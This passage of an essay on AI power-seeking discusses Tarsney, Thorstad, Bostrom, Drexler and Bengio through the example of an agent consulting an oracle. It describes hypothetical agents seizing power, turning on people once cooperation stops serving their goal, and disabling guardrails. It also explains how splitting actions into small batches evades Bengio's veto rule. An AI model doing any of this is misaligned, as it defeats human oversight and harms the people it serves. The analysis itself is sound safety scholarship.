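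| What the position allows | Agent that dreads one outcome and likes the other three equally | Agent that wants one outcome and doesn't care about the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome, leaving the others equally likely | Certain to be satisfied | 1/3 chance |
| Raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each | 5/6 chance | 1/2 chance |

An official who only wants to avoid a civil war would take the first position, and one who only wants to eradicate malaria would take the second. Someone who didn't know the official's goal couldn't rank the two positions by power in a way that would predict the choice.

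The prediction becomes much stronger when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power helps with almost every goal, so an agent may accept large risks to get it. Suppose near-absolute power would give the malaria agent a 95 per cent chance of achieving G, and a failed attempt to gain it would leave the agent with no chance. If its best ordinary plan has a 30 per cent chance of achieving G, it should attempt to gain power when the attempt is more than about 32 per cent likely to succeed (0.30 / 0.95). If the ordinary plan has a 90 per cent chance, that threshold rises to about 95 per cent.

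Whether the pair would seek power depends a lot on who else has an oracle. An official with the only superintelligent adviser in the world might be able to gain near-absolute power. If every ministry, company and rival country has one too, the official is more like an ambitious person today, for whom seizing power is risky and usually a distraction. Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from instrumental convergence about agents in such a world.

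He also separates gaining power from taking it away from others. If friends are ordering pizza and each would accept any toppings another suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza. People compete for power when they want different things and won't defer. A malaria programme would face some of this conflict, because other ministries want the same money.

### From useful power to catastrophic power

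In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power helps with many goals, but argues that predicting disaster also requires showing that agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law.

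This is a good argument about a human official with an oracle, but a weaker one about the agent that Armstrong describes, which takes whatever action has the highest P(G | a). That agent has no scruples unless they are part of G, so it would rob a bank if doing so raised its chance of halving malaria deaths from 60 to 61 per cent.

Thorstad also objects to Turner and colleagues' method of counting states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and where it only does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Developers could then make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. If that sounds absurd because a sensible agent would see that Dreamland hardly differs from shutdown, then the number of states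 is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

The second conclusion seems right. The number of states in a situation depends partly on how someone describes it, and an agent acts on its own goal, not on reshuffled versions of that goal. Thorstad also makes this last point. The theorems are most useful to someone who has no idea what an agent wants, but someone who knows G can ask the oracle directly how much a given amount of power would help.

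Thorstad doubts that developers would give a capable AI such a crude goal. He told the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that a language model acting as the human-level agent would interpret G sensibly. But he tested only the model's answer, not its actions, and a program that just compares forecasts has no such understanding.

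### Goals that need little power

Some goals give the pair little reason to gather more than a modest amount of resources. If ten times the malaria budget raises the chance of success from 30 to 60 per cent, a hundred times the budget might raise it to only 62 per cent. Trying to get a thousand times the budget might provoke enough opposition to lower the chance to 40 per cent. An agent whose goal is to calculate decimals of pi, however, can always use more resources to calculate more of them.

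A modest goal doesn't fully prevent an agent from seeking power. Bostrom points out that even an agent that only wants to make 32 paperclips could use unlimited resources if using them had no downside. It could keep counting the paperclips, becoming very slightly more certain each time that there were 32. The malaria agent could likewise keep paying for better counts of the dead. This happens because the agent always takes the action most likely to succeed. An agent that accepted the first lawful plan with at least a 50 per cent chance of success would stop much sooner, though it would still get rich first if the direct plan had only a 30 per cent chance.

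The people who choose G can also put limits in it, such as "without spending more than the ministry's budget". The pair will then respect the limit as worded, but wording a limit raises the same difficulties as wording a goal. Without such a limit, past good behaviour is weak evidence about future behaviour. Bostrom warns that an agent may cooperate with people as long as this serves its goal and turn against them as soon as it doesn't. An agent that consults an oracle would promptly learn when cooperation no longer served its goal.

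### What an ordinary agent could manage

The human-level agent is slow, has average social skills and can't supervise thousands of people at once. These limits would protect people against some kinds of power-seeking more than others.

Making money would probably be one of the easiest things for the pair to do, since the agent needs no skill to buy the shares the oracle picks. Suppose the agent asks the oracle every morning which share is most likely to rise, buys it, and gains an average of 1 per cent a day. Over 250 trading days its money grows about twelvefold, so $10,000 becomes about $120,000 after a year and $17 million after three. The gains would shrink once the agent's trades were large enough to move prices, or once other traders had oracles, but by then the agent might already have as much money as it needed.

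Taking political power is harder. It involves speeches, alliances and quick reactions to opponents, and the pair does worst at tasks that leave no time to consult the oracle. The agent could use its money to hire people who are good at these things, but they would have aims of their own, and some might report what it was doing. People could also take the oracle away, which would leave the agent a rich official of average ability. That is a safeguard as long as the agent hasn't already secured its own copy of the oracle.

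### Bounded tasks with people in between

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes that developers build many AI services, each of which performs a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a part, so that no single system pursues a broad goal. Together the services could do almost anything, including developing new services, while people made the strategic decisions. Agents would be one kind of product among others, and progress wouldn't depend on them. Drexler argues that the orthogonality thesis limits instrumental convergence, because if high intelligence can go with any goal, it can go with bounded goals that give a system no reason to seek power.

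For the malaria programme, an official might ask one service to divide this year's budget among the districts and another to plan the delivery routes. Both tasks would end before a four-year effort to get rich could help with them. If the official then asked a service how to raise money, other people could object before anyone acted on the answer.

The arrangement works by breaking up the agent's half of the pair, so it helps much less if the official wants G above everything else. That official can ask for a fundraising plan this month, a list of computer suppliers next month and a legal strategy after that, then combine the answers. The official, who chooses the tasks, then supplies the long-term goal. Drexler lists bad actors among the risks of his model and acknowledges that the services could help people build dangerous agents.

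He also expects competition to give people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. That may be optimistic when speed matters, since a rival whose AI decides by itself doesn't have to wait for people to deliberate.

### Vetoing harmful actions

The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose could also restrain the pair. One of their examples of a harmful event H is a concentration of economic, computing or political resources in a single actor beyond some set level, which is just what worries people about power-seeking. For an agent's actions, the rule would be to veto action a if

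logit P(H | do(a)) − logit P(H | do(nothing)) ≥ α

where logit means the log-odds and α is the threshold. Suppose H is that one organisation controls a tenth of the country's computing power, and that this has a 1 per cent chance of happening if the agent does nothing. The plan to get rich first raises the chance to 3 per cent, which increases the log-odds by 1.12. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail vetoes the plan. Hiring health workers barely changes the log-odds, so the agent can go ahead.

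An agent could get past this rule by taking small steps. If it bought its computers in 100 batches, and each purchase raised the log-odds by 0.04, every purchase would pass, but together they would raise the log-odds by 4 and the chance of H from 1 per cent to about 36 per cent. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and add a limit for the whole period of use, which people could divide among the decisions. If a total limit of 0.5 were divided equally among 100 decisions, each could raise the log-odds by only 0.005, and the guardrail would veto every batch.

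Doing nothing isn't always safe either. If the agent runs the flood response, a veto could leave people without medicine, so the designers need to specify a cautious default action. They also have to choose H, which Bengio and colleagues leave to people and call a very difficult question. They add that a definition of harm that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the whole problem of giving AI systems the right goals.

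In the example, the veto lowers the agent's chance of success from 60 to 30 per cent, so an agent that cares only about G has a reason to remove the guardrail. If H also includes escaping human oversight, the guardrail should veto the agent's attempts to disable it, as long as the agent can act only through the code that runs the check. A person who controls that code can bypass the check.

### A user who removes the veto

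Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system", and leave the safety of such systems to future work. Bengio told Wiblin that if someone who wanted AIs to replace humanity removed the guardrail, or told the AI to fend for itself, the AI would be as dangerous as one that had developed such goals by accident.

Making the oracle more honest doesn't help here, because accurate forecasts are as useful to a would-be dictator as to a health official. A person who wants to rule the country has power as a final goal, and the pair will pursue it as competently as any other goal, so the danger doesn't depend on instrumental convergence.

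Bengio now thinks a small group using AI to concentrate power is probably more likely than people accidentally losing control of AI, partly because he believes he has found a technical way to prevent that loss of control. He wants countries to agree to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits, and not use it to dominate others. He would also prefer many parties to share control of very strong AI, rather than one or two companies or governments holding it.

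If Tarsney is right, spreading control would also weaken the pair's incentive to seek power, because near-absolute power would be much harder to reach. But if each party ran its own oracle, each could remove its own guardrail. Bengio suggests that a group of countries, ideally the whole world, should decide jointly how to use the AI, so that no party could make that choice alone.
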